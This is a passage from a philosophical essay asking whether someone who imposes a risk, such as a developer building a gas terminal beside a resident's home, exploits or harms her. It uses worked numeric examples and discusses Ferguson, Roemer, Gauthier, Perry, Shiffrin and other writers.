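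If D pays nothing, B has a serious complaint whether or not she counts as a party. Her status matters if he pays 25. Suppose that the fair payment is 60, which splits the surplus equally. If B is a party to a dealing with D, he has paid her 35 too little, and her complaint about that still stands. If she is an outsider, her complaint is about harm, and judged ex ante she has not been harmed, because 25 exceeds her expected loss of 20. D therefore did not owe her the other 35.

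If D pays 60, B has no complaint about shares or expected harm on either view. This is slightly uncomfortable, because D still put her at risk without her consent. If he still wrongs her, it must be for another reason, such as a right not to be put at risk without permission. Ferguson allows for this, since he says that dealing with someone without her consent typically wrongs her.

To decide whether B has a complaint about the 25, we need to know why she would have any claim to a share of D's gains. In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, Kates (2022) explains where such claims come from by comparing two ways of making a cake. If a man bakes it alone and offers his neighbour a slice, she cannot complain that the slice is small. If he supplies the oven and ingredients and a friend supplies the skill, the cake belongs to both of them. He was free to bake with someone else,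 but he cannot decide alone how much his friend gets. Kates argues that sweatshop workers are like the friend, and that their employers typically owe them more than the wage they agreed to.

B did none of the work, so she seems more like the neighbour, in which case 25 is a generous share. But D has also used something of hers. If the man had taken his neighbour's flour without asking, he would owe her at least for the flour, and she could claim with some justification that part of the cake was hers.

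The share B could claim depends on how much exposing her added to D's profit. In the version where D could have bought safety equipment for 30, the surplus from exposing her is only 10 (the 30 he saved minus the 20 she lost) rather than 80, and a payment of 25 splits it equally. She then has no complaint that D paid 35 too little, even if she counts as a party. If D could not have earned the 100 without exposing her, she has a better claim to a share of the whole.

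### What D was free to do instead

An employer's duty to pay fairly is usually conditional, since he may hire nobody but must pay fairly if he hires someone. This puzzles defenders of the non-worseness claim, who think that a beneficial deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if the person offering it was free not to deal. Faraci, in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, notes that Wertheimer stated the claim as an exploiter's defence but rejected it himself. Powell and Zwolinski, whom Faraci quotes, allow that a relationship can create new duties but find it implausible that workers cannot waive them.

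D's position is different if he had a duty not to endanger B. That duty does not depend on his choosing to deal with her. An employer can choose between hiring nobody and hiring on fair terms. D can leave B alone, and he can perhaps endanger her if she agrees, but he was never free to endanger her and pay nothing. So his claim that she is better off with his payment than with nothing depends on what "nothing" means. The table compares B's position with three baselines, again supposing that 60 is the fair payment.

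| D pays B | Compared with being endangered and unpaid | Compared with being left alone | Compared with a payment of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −60 |
| 10 | +10 | −10 | −50 |
| 25 | +25 | +5 | −35 |
| 60 | +60 | +40 | 0 |

A job applicant who gets nothing from an employer is as well off as if the employer had left them alone, but B is 20 worse off if D endangers her and pays nothing than if he leaves her alone. A payment of 10 makes her better off than if D had endangered her without paying, but still worse off than if he had never come. D can call the payment a benefit only if the comparison starts after he has put her in danger.

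Wenner and Gray (2026), in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, argue that the usual baseline of no transaction goes together with the usual assumption that A has a right not to transact. They cite Wertheimer, who used this baseline because he made that assumption, but conceded that the assumption is sometimes questionable, for example when A has a duty to rescue B. In Wenner and Gray's example, A steals something that B needs and then offers to sell her some of it at the ordinary market price. Both are better off than they were just before the sale, but A owes B better terms than a stranger would, and his offer may even be coercive.

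D could also put B under this kind of pressure. Suppose he tells her he is going ahead, and she can either sign a consent form for 10 or get nothing. She signs, because −10 is better than −20. If D had no right to go ahead without her agreement, he has threatened to do something impermissible, and on Ferguson's account her signature does not cancel her complaint. Many sweatshop owners are cleared by the argument that they threaten to walk away, which they are free to do. That argument does not clear D, because a resident to whom he had offered 10 would welcome his walking away, which would leave her at 0 instead of −10.

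For many people exposed to a risk, consent will be less clear-cut, perhaps because they knew about the danger and cashed D's cheque without protest. Ferguson accepts that consent may come in degrees. If A threatens to flick B's ear unless she gives him a bite of her sandwich, her consent may be partly valid because the threat is so minor. Her consent becomes less valid as the threatened harm grows, and Ferguson prefers to say that consent cancels unfairness only when its validity is above some threshold. Consent given by cashing a cheque probably falls below that threshold when the threat is a chance of dying in an explosion.

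D has a better defence if he pays 25, because B is then 5 better off than if he had left her alone. But the non-worseness claim also requires her agreement, which he does not have. Faraci considers a version without that requirement, under which an optional interaction cannot be wrong if everyone gains, even if it involves coercion. He points out that this version would beg the question against employees who complain that they never consented. Telling them that they gained assumes that only gains matter, which they dispute.

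But B's gain limits the complaints she can make. Ferguson's objection to the interest theory applies to her when D pays 25. She is then better off with both the danger and the money than with neither, so her interest in being well off cannot give her a right against that combination. The objection doesn't apply if D pays 0 or 10, because she would be better off left alone. At 25, she has to appeal either to an interest in deciding for herself which dangers to live with, or to the will theory, under which D acted wrongly by ignoring her power to refuse.

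If B had that power, being left alone was worth more than 0 to her, because she would have kept a permission for which D would have paid up to 100, or up to 30 if he could have bought safety equipment instead. By going ahead, D took the permission and set the price himself, whereas an employer who passes over an applicant takes nothing from her. This is a reason to compare B's position with what she would have got by bargaining. D may answer that he would have given up the project if he had needed everyone's agreement. If so, her real alternative was 0, and his failure to ask cost her no money. This answer is stronger for a developer with a million neighbours than for one with six, because he could have asked all six.

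D may also have helped to worsen B's alternatives. Wenner and Gray contrast a tow-truck driver, who probably did not cause the breakdown he profits from, with companies that help to create the weakness of the people they deal with. When China proposed stronger protections for workers, American business groups warned that the reforms would be prohibitively expensive and would damage foreign investment, and the final law protected workers less than the draft. Companies that lobby this way cannot treat workers' poor alternatives as a given when they argue that the wages they offer are better. Wenner and Gray think this holds even if the companies did not originally cause the workers' poverty. Similarly, suppose D had persuaded the government to drop a rule that made developers pay residents 40. A payment of 25 would still leave B better off than if D had stayed away, but 15 worse off than under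 that rule.

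## Does someone who imposes a risk take advantage of the people exposed?

B may be able to show that a payment of 25 is too small, but to show that D exploits her, she also has to show that he takes advantage of her. Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, treats these as separate requirements and criticises theories that include only one. On his view, an exploiter has to gain from the other person, and in the right way, not just prosper while she does badly. If D pays nothing, he clearly prospers and B clearly does badly, but it is much less clear that he gains anything from her.

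### Would D gain less without her?

Exploiters usually gain both from their victims and at their victims' expense. An employer who underpays a worker gains from her because she makes the goods he sells, and gains at her expense because a fair wage would have left her with more of the money. But one can happen without the other. Feinberg's driver in the fog gains from the car in front without making its driver worse off. D, by contrast, leaves B 20 worse off and gains nothing from her.

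A simple way to check whether one person gains from another is to imagine the other person absent. The stranger would have $1,000 less if the hiker had never entered the desert, but D would still gain 100 if B did not exist. He might even be slightly better off, since she could not complain or ask for money. Her presence adds to his profit only if she also works for him, buys from him or, if D is an AI company, supplies data that it uses.

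The disappearance test works better if we imagine that everyone in the person's position is gone, rather than that person alone. An employer with a hundred desperate applicants gains from a worker's labour, yet he would lose nothing if only she disappeared, because he could replace her the same day. If everyone in her position disappeared, he would have no workers, whereas D would still have his 100 if the whole neighbourhood were empty.

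The length of the absence we imagine also matters, as Hubin and Lambeth (1988) point out about a similar test in *Providing for Rights*. If B helped to build the terminal ten years ago, D would be worse off if she had never been born, but only because he would have lost her work. To find out whether D gains from exposing B, we should imagine only that she is out of range while the danger lasts.

Someone can also gain from another person's presence without exploiting her. Marxists argue that unemployed people keep wages low by competing for jobs, so employers would earn less if the unemployed disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this would show that employers exploit the people they employ, not the unemployed. So the disappearance test is more useful for ruling out exploitation than for proving it.

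The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Marxist class analysis*, includes a similar requirement in his definition of exploitation. He argues that exploiters need the people they exploit because they live off their labour, while a group that merely shuts others out of land or other resources may not need them. He contrasts white settlers in South Africa, who depended on indigenous farm workers and miners, with settlers in North America, who took the land but did not rely on Native American labour. He calls the North American case non-exploitative oppression, and thinks the settlers could pursue genocide because they did not need the people they had dispossessed. So D does not defend himself by showing that he doesn't need B. Not being needed may leave her worse off, because workers can strike or slow down, whereas she has nothing to withhold and D would probably be relieved if she moved away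 in protest.

### Means and side effects

Philosophers draw a similar line in the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, someone may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. For example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die, and another bombs the same number of people to frighten the enemy into surrendering. D resembles the first pilot, who would succeed just as well if the houses were empty, whereas the second needs people in them.

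Warren Quinn recast the doctrine of double effect as a distinction between direct and indirect agency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). The version he defends in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) covers any choice in which someone directly intends to affect a person and will harm her by doing so, even without intending to.

This broader version helps to identify developers who do use the people they endanger. Suppose D wants to know how long a cheap valve will last, and fits it under B's street because the residents will smell a leak and report it. He hopes nobody gets hurt. But he needs residents there because he would learn nothing on an empty street, so he has made B part of his experiment. If she is injured, he has harmed her through direct agency. He also comes close to meeting Stephen Munzer's definition in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia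 of Philosophy text, under which people exploit others if they benefit by using them as a tool or resource in a way that causes serious harm.

Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it involves an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. D presumes this about B if he is testing the valve, but not if he is simply running a terminal, though he may then be acting as if her safety hardly mattered. Running the terminal can still be wrong on Quinn's view, since he claims only that direct agency needs a better justification.

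Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues that Quinn's explanation fails as an account of wrongness. Some acts that the doctrine should permit can be done for the same objectionable reasons, so his explanation would imply that they are wrong too. If she is right, we should hesitate to say that using B is always worse than ignoring B. But the two kinds of conduct would still be distinct, and only the developer with the valve benefits from B's presence.

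### Exploiting a situation and exploiting a person

Robert Goodin separates exploitation in general from the exploitation of people. As Ferguson reports his view, we exploit something when we take advantage of an unusual situation or make unusual use of an ordinary one. People who hand out advertising at the gates of a concert exploit the concert without necessarily wronging anybody. Even using someone's body without consent may be harmless. Goodin's example is a spectator at an outdoor event who stands in a larger person's shadow to keep the sun out of his eyes.

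D may exploit a situation in this sense, such as a gap in the planning rules that lets him build beside houses, or a new shipping route that makes a quiet harbour valuable. It doesn't follow that he exploits the people who live nearby.

Goodin's duty to protect the vulnerable makes it wrong, for example, to play for advantage against someone who is no match for us or whose grave misfortune gives us the advantage. Anyone whose choices can affect another person's interests has a responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility is stronger the more he can affect them. D surely has a strong responsibility to protect B, who could die if D neglects a valve.

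Goodin distinguishes failing to protect someone from using her weakness for one's own gain, and counts only the second as exploitation. On this view, a developer who endangers a resident because he never thinks about her fails to protect her but doesn't exploit her. He would be exploiting the residents if he chose their neighbourhood because they were too poor to hire lawyers.

After the terminal opens, D could go from imposing a risk on the residents to taking advantage of them. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text quotes Goodin's conditions for an exploitable dependency. The relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something that the stronger supplies, she depends on him in particular for it, and he can decide whether to supply it. Once the terminal is running, B needs D to maintain it, nobody else can do so, and he decides how much to spend. If he then refuses to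 replace a worn valve unless the residents drop their opposition to a second terminal, he is exploiting that dependency. He also now needs something from them. Before this demand, B depended on him in the same way, but he had not used her dependence to get anything.

### Parasites and free-riders

The philosopher David Gauthier distinguished free-riders from parasites. A free-rider enjoys a benefit without helping to pay for it, like a shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that other shipowners fund. The shipowner can reason that "if others are producing the good, I will receive it without contributing" (*The Free Rider Problem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He needs the others to pay for the lighthouse but doesn't add to their costs. A parasite gets a benefit by shifting some of its cost onto someone else. D looks like a parasite because he adds 20 to B's costs and doesn't need her.

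Yet D does not break Gauthier's own rule against taking advantage. As Hubin and Lambeth quote it, the rule "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". We apply it by comparing each person's position with what it would have been if the other person were absent. Torek notes that Gauthier took the rule to express the idea of not taking advantage of people.

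Gauthier illustrates the rule with people who fish along a river. One of them dumps waste upstream and kills many of the fish downstream. The person who fishes there is worse off than if the polluter were absent, but the polluter is no better off than if he had the river to himself, so he has not broken the rule. Likewise, B is 20 worse off than she would be without D, and D is no better off than he would be without B.

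D is therefore a parasite if we ask who bears the costs of his activity, but not if parasites must be better off than they would be without their hosts. Hubin and Lambeth observe that many people would take the fishing example to show that the rule is too weak. They also object to another version, which lets people worsen others' situations when they could not otherwise avoid worsening their own. That version doesn't require the harm to others to be proportionate to the loss avoided. If making the terminal safe would cost D 30, he could instead impose an expected loss on B of 20, or even 20,000.

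Two of their other examples suggest that the rule does not match wrongdoing very closely. A bounty hunter who catches a fugitive for a fee gains from him and leaves him worse off, but seems to do nothing wrong. In the other example, an unscrupulous doctor gives people a drug that puts them into an eight-hour trance, and has them work in his laboratory until they wake fully rested. He certainly uses them, though they never notice any loss. Hubin and Lambeth expect Gauthier to reply that the victims would prefer not to be used, and are therefore worse off even if they never find out.

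The doctor gets a night's work from people while placing almost no burden on them, whereas D places a real burden on B and gains nothing. Most of us would readily say that the doctor exploits his victims, which suggests that exploitation has more to do with using people than with burdening them. Vrousalis gives another reason not to equate parasitism with exploitation. If we did, sick and disabled people who live on money redistributed from workers would count as exploiting those workers.

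### What could B take with her?

John Roemer also tests for exploitation by imagining that people withdraw, but he lets them take something with them. Roemer (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, sets out three conditions under which the rest of society exploits a group in the capitalist way:

1. The group would be better off if it left with an equal share per head of society's productive, transferable assets, such as machines.
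2. The rest of society would be worse off if this happened.
3. The rest of society would also be worse off if the group left with only its own assets.

Roemer describes other kinds of exploitation by varying what the leavers may take in the first two conditions. Ferguson explains that they take only their own possessions in the test for feudal exploitation, and that in the test for socialist exploitation they take an equal share of talents and skills as well. People may therefore agree about all the facts but disagree about whether capitalism exploits workers, because they have different views of what workers are entitled to.

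Suppose D and B are the only people in society and D pays nothing, so he is at 100 and she is at −20. For simplicity, assume half of D's assets would earn half as much.

| B leaves with | B would have | D would have | Who gains and who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belongings, but the danger follows her | −20 | 100 | Nothing changes |
| Her belongings and freedom from the danger | 0 | 100 | B gains, D loses nothing |
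| Freedom from the danger and half of D's assets | 50 | 50 | B gains, D loses |

If B leaves with only her freedom from exposure, D does not exploit her, because he loses nothing when she goes. If she also takes half his assets, she meets the first two conditions. But she would have met them even if D had never endangered anybody. He would have had 100 and she 0, and an equal split would still have given each of them 50. The result comes from the difference in their wealth and does not depend on her exposure to the risk.

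Ferguson makes the same point with two groups on separate desert islands who do not know about each other. One group has $15 million and the other $5 million, so an equal division would give each $10 million. The richer group meets the first two conditions for exploiting the poorer one, though the two have never interacted.

Roemer's third condition rules out exploitation both in the islands case and by D. If B moves away with her own belongings, D still gains 100. A case involving a pure bystander can never meet this condition, because by definition the developer loses nothing when she leaves.

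The philosopher Julius Sensat objected that people can exploit others without depending on them. Suppose I force you to make me hamburgers every day although I own a freezer with a lifetime's supply. Sensat argued that I am exploiting you even though I could manage without you. Ferguson replies that I would still have fewer hamburgers if you stopped. Roemer's condition requires only that the exploiter would lose something, however little he would miss it. D does not depend on B even in this weak sense, because B makes nothing for D.

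B could object that her assets include more than her belongings. If she has a right not to be endangered, she could stay where she is and withdraw her permission. D would then be worse off, because he would have to spend 30 on safety equipment or, if no equipment would work, give up the whole 100. This departs somewhat from Roemer, who was thinking of productive assets. But it shows that the conclusion that D does not depend on B rests partly on assuming that she does not own her permission.

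The result is stranger if D pays B 25, which leaves him at 75 and her at +5. If she then left with only her belongings and her safety, she would fall to 0 and he would rise to 100, so B is exploiting D under the feudal version of the first two conditions. Sensat had a similar example in which Able grows food for himself and for Unable, who cannot work. Unable would do worse alone and Able would do better, so Unable counts as the exploiter, whether Able is his friend or his slave. Sensat concluded that the test leaves out power. Roemer mentioned a further condition, that the exploiters dominate the exploited, but did not use it in his formal analysis. With that condition, B would at least not count as exploiting D, since he decides whether to put a gas terminal beside her house.

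### The exposed as unpaid insurers

Vrousalis starts from a much looser definition, which he calls a platitude, on which A exploits B if and only if A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of her. A social relationship here is any relationship between agents that a complete social science would describe, and endangering someone probably qualifies. His own theory, on which the wrong in exploitation is domination, is stricter.

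D still has to benefit from the relationship, and Vrousalis takes this to require a meaningful causal interaction with B. He also distinguishes the weakness that makes exploitation possible from what the exploiter uses. For example, a worker's poverty enables her employer to exploit her ability to work. The residents' lack of lawyers might enable D to exploit B, but we would still need to identify what D uses. The best candidate is B's ability to absorb losses.

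Suppose D runs the terminal through a company that holds only 10 in assets and passes its profits straight to him. There is a 2 per cent chance of an accident that costs the neighbours 1,000. If it happens, the company pays them 10 and closes. The company's expected loss is therefore 0.2 (2 per cent of 10), and the neighbours' is 19.8 (2 per cent of 990). An insurer would have to charge at least 19.8 to cover the part that D's company cannot pay. The neighbours receive no premium for bearing that part, so they look like unpaid insurers.

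This arrangement also makes accidents more likely. Suppose a safety inspection would cost 5 and halve the chance of an explosion. It would reduce the neighbours' expected loss by 9.9 and the company's by only 0.1, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. A company with assets of 2,000 would bear the whole expected loss of 20, so it would spend 5 to save 10. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment has little effect on a company that cannot pay it.

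The comparison with insurance has an important flaw, however. An ordinary insurer takes over a loss that would otherwise fall on its customer. If the insurer disappeared, the customer would have to bear the loss or find another insurer, whereas if the neighbours disappeared, there would be no loss to bear and D's company would save its 0.2. The neighbours insure D only against having to pay for what he does to them.

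The argument works much better for people who put money into the terminal. Suppose B lives far away and lends the company 990 to build it, and the company can repay her only if the terminal survives. With a 2 per cent chance of an explosion, she again has an expected loss of 19.8. If D hides the danger so that she charges no extra interest for it, she supplies 19.8 worth of cover for nothing. D could not have built the terminal without her money or someone else's. He takes advantage of her as a lender, but he doesn't take advantage of the people who live next door in this way.

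### Is a saved cost taken from someone?

D saves the price of insurance, though the neighbours may not be supplying him with it. He also saves 30 if he leaves out the safety equipment, which is worth as much to him as earning 30. Whether he gains that 30 from B depends on what we compare his position with. He has 100 now and would have 100 if B were not there, so on that comparison he gains nothing from her. If he had protected her he would have 70, so compared with that he gains 30.

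Someone can take advantage of another person without being better off than if that person had never existed, so making that comparison gives the wrong answer in some everyday cases. Suppose a driver dents a parked car and owes the owner 30. He finds out that she is too frail to pursue him, and does not pay. He is no better off than if she and her car had never existed, but he has still taken advantage of her frailty and has 30 that should have gone to her.

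Allen Wood (1995) would probably not call this exploitation. In *Exploitation*, he defines exploiting someone as using her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and the driver does not use the owner. On Zwolinski's definition, which requires only taking unfair advantage of a weakness, the driver does exploit her. Ordinary usage seems to allow either answer, though we would more naturally say that he took advantage of her frailty than that he exploited her.

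B is vulnerable in two ways. An explosion could kill her, and she may be unable to make D protect her. D gains nothing from the first, since he would still have his 100 if she were immune to explosions. A surgeon, by contrast, earns money because patients have diseased livers, so Vrousalis objects that surgeons would count as exploiters if everyone who benefits from another person's vulnerability did. But D does gain from B's inability to make him protect her, because he would have to buy the equipment if she could get a court order.

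This changes the case of the developer at the deep harbour, who did not choose the residents for their weakness. He still profits from that weakness if they cannot make him spend 30 on safety. The developer who went looking for poor neighbours may deserve more blame, but both developers keep the 30 because the residents cannot make them spend it.

The saving counts as something taken from B only if D owed her the protection. I save money by not hiring a guard for a stranger's house, and the stranger cannot make me hire one, but I am not taking advantage of the stranger. The driver is different because he already owes the money. If D had a duty to make the terminal safe, he has kept 30 that he should have spent on B, and he could keep it because she is weak. If he had no such duty, he has merely declined to do her a favour. B therefore cannot use the charge of exploitation to prove that D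 owed her protection, because the charge is true only if he did.

A payment of 25 weakens the charge even if D did owe B the equipment. If D had provided the equipment, he would have had 70 and B would have had 0. With the payment, he has 75 and she has 5, so each is 5 better off by their own valuations. D has taken advantage of his ability to choose between the two without asking her.

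## Is exposure to a risk a harm in itself?

B could drop the charge of exploitation and complain instead that D harmed her. If the terminal explodes, D can hardly deny it. But with a 2 per cent chance of an accident, the terminal will most probably close without having hurt anybody, and D can then question whether he harmed her. Rowe raises the same question in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* about a drunk driver who narrowly misses a man on the pavement. The man never notices. The driver plausibly wronged him, but it is less clear that she left him worse off.

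Philosophers call a risk pure when the harm never comes about and the person exposed never learns of the danger. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, and no bullet fires. If the housemate hears about it in the morning, she may lose sleep, buy a lock or move out. Residents who lie awake worrying about a gas terminal have likewise lost something, whether or not it ever explodes. Philosophers set these cases aside because fear is a familiar harm. They disagree about whether a pure risk also harms the person exposed to it.

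### Safety as an interest

Most writers in this debate accept Joel Feinberg's view that a harm is a setback to one of a person's interests, such as her health or her freedom from coercion. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, counts avoiding unwanted risks among these interests. As Rowe reports her argument, we prefer not to have a chance of suffering a harm, other things being equal, and thwarting a preference harms the person who has it. On this argument, D harms B by exposing her to a risk, even if nothing else happens. B's reservation price of 20 seems to support this, since she would hardly want payment for bearing a risk that left her no worse off. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, adds that more and more courts compensate patients whose doctors reduced their chances of a good outcome. However, those patients have usually suffered the bad outcome too.

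Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, denies that risk is a harm. He thinks we have core interests in things such as life, health, dignity and freedom from pain. Because I have an interest in not being injured, I also have an interest in your not trying to injure me and not putting me at risk of injury. These further interests are secondary in that they matter because protecting them usually helps to protect the core ones, and a setback to them alone is not a harm. Perry gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to turn a pirouette at a certain time. If the person they promised never relied on the promise and never finds out it was broken, the promisor has failed in a duty but has not harmed anyone. Perry thinks we may similarly have a right not to be exposed to some risks, even though the exposure does not harm us.

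Bowen supports Perry's conclusion with an example about skiing. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he doesn't go, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good. Similarly, most of us want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. B certainly does, since she is risk-neutral and her price of 20 includes nothing for the danger itself.

Perhaps some people want safety for its own sake. Finkelstein could then say that D harms them, but not a neighbour who wants safety only to avoid being blown up. Bowen finds this difference implausible, and concludes that even if risks sometimes harm people, this cannot be the general reason why risks matter morally. Zhou defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, arguing that unwanted risks can harm the people exposed to them, but describes the position as widely unpopular.

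Bowen also objects that treating risk as a harm gives odd totals when an accident happens. Suppose B faces a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and her neighbour a 1 per cent chance, and both lose it. If exposure had harmed them by 20 and 10, their total harms would be 1,020 and 1,010, although they suffered the same loss. Finkelstein answers that the loss absorbs the earlier harm, so each total is 1,000. But then the accident itself harmed B by only 980 and her neighbour by 990, which implies that it harmed B less because she had been at greater risk.

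Finkelstein's defenders could compare B to the owner of a bond worth 1,000 that falls to 980 when the borrower gets into difficulty. If the borrower then defaults, the owner loses the remaining 980, and nobody finds that strange. But the fall in price was a real loss because the owner could have sold the bond for 980, whereas B can't sell her chance of survival.

### Lost options

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on someone sets back their autonomy, which requires a range of acceptable options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who stay at home and never hear of the trap. With enough traps, they would have no safe way to go anywhere. On this view, a risk can harm people without affecting their bodies, property or peace of mind.

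The view works less well for brief dangers. The Jotwell reviewer imagines a gunman who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone eating dinner and pulls the trigger. The hammer falls on an empty chamber, and the diner's options return to what they were. A comment on the review compares two threats to a person in a chair: a gun that will kill her if she sits still, and a contraption that will kill her if she moves. The contraption rules out far more options. Yet if she intends to stay in the chair, the gun seems to interfere with her more seriously.

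Oberdiek's argument fits B's case better than the diner's, because D's terminal may operate for thirty years, and B cannot live safely in her own house while it does. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city, but the terminal endangers B where she lives. Bowen's objection about babies is harder to answer. A baby next door has no autonomous choices for D to restrict, so on Oberdiek's argument, D would harm B by exposing her to the risk but would not harm the baby, even though the baby could die in the same explosion.

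### Being made a target

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes a similar objection using the case of a person in a coma. Somebody who fires at the patient and misses has not limited the patient's freedom of movement, but has plainly done something serious. Placani thinks the shooter has set back the patient's interest in dignity by making the patient a target, and Perry counts dignity as a core interest. She points out that Perry reaches his conclusion that exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm by assuming that risks do not affect core interests, which her case calls into question.

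Placani limits her argument to people who impose a risk because they want the harm to happen. She allows that reckless or negligent people may also damage others' dignity, but does not say when. D wants his terminal to stay intact, so her argument doesn't apply to him. To extend it, B would have to show that D treats her with contempt by going ahead without asking. That seems plausible if he never considered her safety, and less so if he paid her 60 and bought the best valves available.

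Even when a gunman shoots at someone, the insult may not come from the risk. If he fires a blank that he believes is a bullet, he shows the same disregard for his victim's life as if it were real, although he could not have hurt her. Rowe concludes that Placani has at most shown that insulting acts harm people. Bowen thinks that endangering people is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so Placani cannot use disrespect to explain why risks matter.

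### Is the risk in the evidence or in the world?

These accounts also rely on different kinds of probability. In the evidential sense, a 2 per cent risk means that a reasonable person with the available evidence would put the chance of an explosion at 2 per cent. In the objective sense that Finkelstein uses, it means roughly that 2 in every 100 terminals like this one explode. Oberdiek uses an evidential standard, according to Rowe, and Placani combines the two.

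Rowe argues that neither kind of risk can harm anybody. He uses the case of the blank to argue against the evidential kind. Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam and reasonably believes that one chamber holds a bullet. On her evidence, he has a 1-in-6 chance of being shot. In fact he has no chance of being shot, and her belief alone does nothing to him. Similarly, if D's engineers have good reason to suspect that a valve is faulty when it is actually perfect, their suspicion doesn't make B worse off.

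To argue that objective risk is not in itself a harm, Rowe imagines a machine that spins twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. A perfect predictor knows that 13 won't come out. Someone who was looking after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so Rowe infers that the risk isn't harming Adam.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that an objective probability is the best judgment anyone could make with all the relevant facts. If perfect prediction is possible, Adam's chance of being shot was always zero, so he was never at risk. If it isn't, the risk is a fact about the world, like the temperature, which can make running unsafe whether or not the runner knows how hot it is.

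This answers Rowe's objection, but it may mean that few pure risks exist. If a perfectly informed observer could foresee whether D's terminal will explode, B faces either certain disaster or no danger. It also doesn't answer Perry, who can agree that the risk is a fact about the world and still deny that it sets back the kind of interest that matters for harm. Counting similar cases has a different drawback, since the first terminal of its kind has no others to compare it with.

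### Before and after the outcome

We can ask whether D makes B worse off on balance, either ex ante (by worsening her prospects) or ex post, without deciding whether exposure is a harm in itself. The table again assumes a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

| D pays B | Ex ante | Ex post, no accident | Ex post, accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 20 | 0 | +20 | −980 |
| 25 | +5 | +25 | −975 |
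| 60 | +40 | +60 | −940 |

Ex ante, D harms B only if he pays less than 20. Ex post, he leaves her far worse off if the terminal explodes, whatever he pays. If it doesn't explode, she is no worse off even if he pays nothing, because she ends at 0, where she started.

Harm therefore explains B's complaint well if D pays nothing, at least before the outcome is known, and if the disaster happens, whatever he paid. It explains her complaint much less well in the other cases. If we judge only ex post, D harms her in one case out of fifty and does nothing to her in the other forty-nine, although he made the same decision each time. If we judge only ex ante, he never harms her as long as he pays at least 20, and she cannot call the explosion a harm even if it happens. It seems better to keep both judgments and say which one we mean.

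The question is more pressing when many people are exposed. If D's factory gives each of 1,000 residents a separate 2 per cent chance of a serious illness, he can expect about 20 of them to fall ill and is virtually certain to harm somebody. If a terminal instead carries a 2 per cent chance of a single explosion that would hit all 1,000, there is a 98 per cent chance that its owner harms nobody. Each resident has the same prospects in both cases, and a payment of 25 leaves each of them 5 better off ex ante. But unlike the terminal owner, who can hope to harm nobody, the factory owner knows that he will profit while some residents fall ill.

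D may also say that another developer would have built an identical terminal if he had not. A counterfactual test compares what happened to B with what would have happened otherwise, so on that test D would not have harmed her even if his terminal exploded. Perry rejects this test and asks instead whether someone caused a person's interests to become worse than they were before. He cites a real case in which two separately started fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The counterfactual test implies that neither fire harmed the owner, which would be a strange conclusion. On Perry's test, D harms B if his terminal explodes, even if another developer would have built the same one.

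### Does a payment cancel a harm?

The figure of −975 combines the payment and the injury into a single total. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin questions this approach with a story about a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island but cannot contact them. He flies over and drops gold ingots worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone. One ingot breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and agrees that he is better off overall, but he is not sure he would have accepted the risk if asked.

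Shiffrin thinks the rich man with the ingots still harmed him. Feinberg would disagree, judging by his view that a rescuer who has to break someone's arm to save her life does not harm her, because the rescue outweighs the injury. Perry agrees with Shiffrin. He thinks health, dignity, privacy and property do not reduce to a single interest, so there is no common total in which a benefit could cancel a harm, though the benefit may justify the harm. Shiffrin adds that injuring someone is easier to justify when it saves her from something worse than when it makes her richer. A developer who sends cheques to comfortable residents is more like the rich man than the rescuer.

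If Shiffrin is right, D cannot subtract his payment from the harm when the terminal explodes. He harmed B by 1,000 and separately gave her 25. But Shiffrin's argument gives B's complaint much less support if there is no explosion. Most of the islanders got gold without being injured. They had been in danger of a broken arm or worse, but they can complain of harm only if the danger itself harmed them.

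B could make two controversial claims together, that exposure is a harm and that payments do not cancel harms. D would then harm her whether he paid 0, 25 or 60. But he would also harm her if she had read the terms, thought them over and signed a contract to bear the danger for 25. As Perry observes, consenting to a harm does not usually make it harmless. So harm alone cannot explain why it matters that D never asked. Shiffrin's account of harm might, because it counts as harms conditions that conflict strongly with what a person would rationally will. Perry worries that this makes harm too subjective. The account also may not help B, since she could rationally will to have the danger and the 25 together.

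B might also appeal to Feinberg, who, as Placani explains, thinks that breaking a promise to someone sets back her interest in settling her own future, even if she luckily ends up better off. D similarly settled part of B's future for her, even if he paid 60 and the terminal never exploded. But this harm would have little to do with gas or explosions, and Feinberg says that harming someone in this sense is much the same as wronging her. B would still have to explain why D wronged her by deciding without her.

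## Can people be wronged by a risk without being harmed or exploited?

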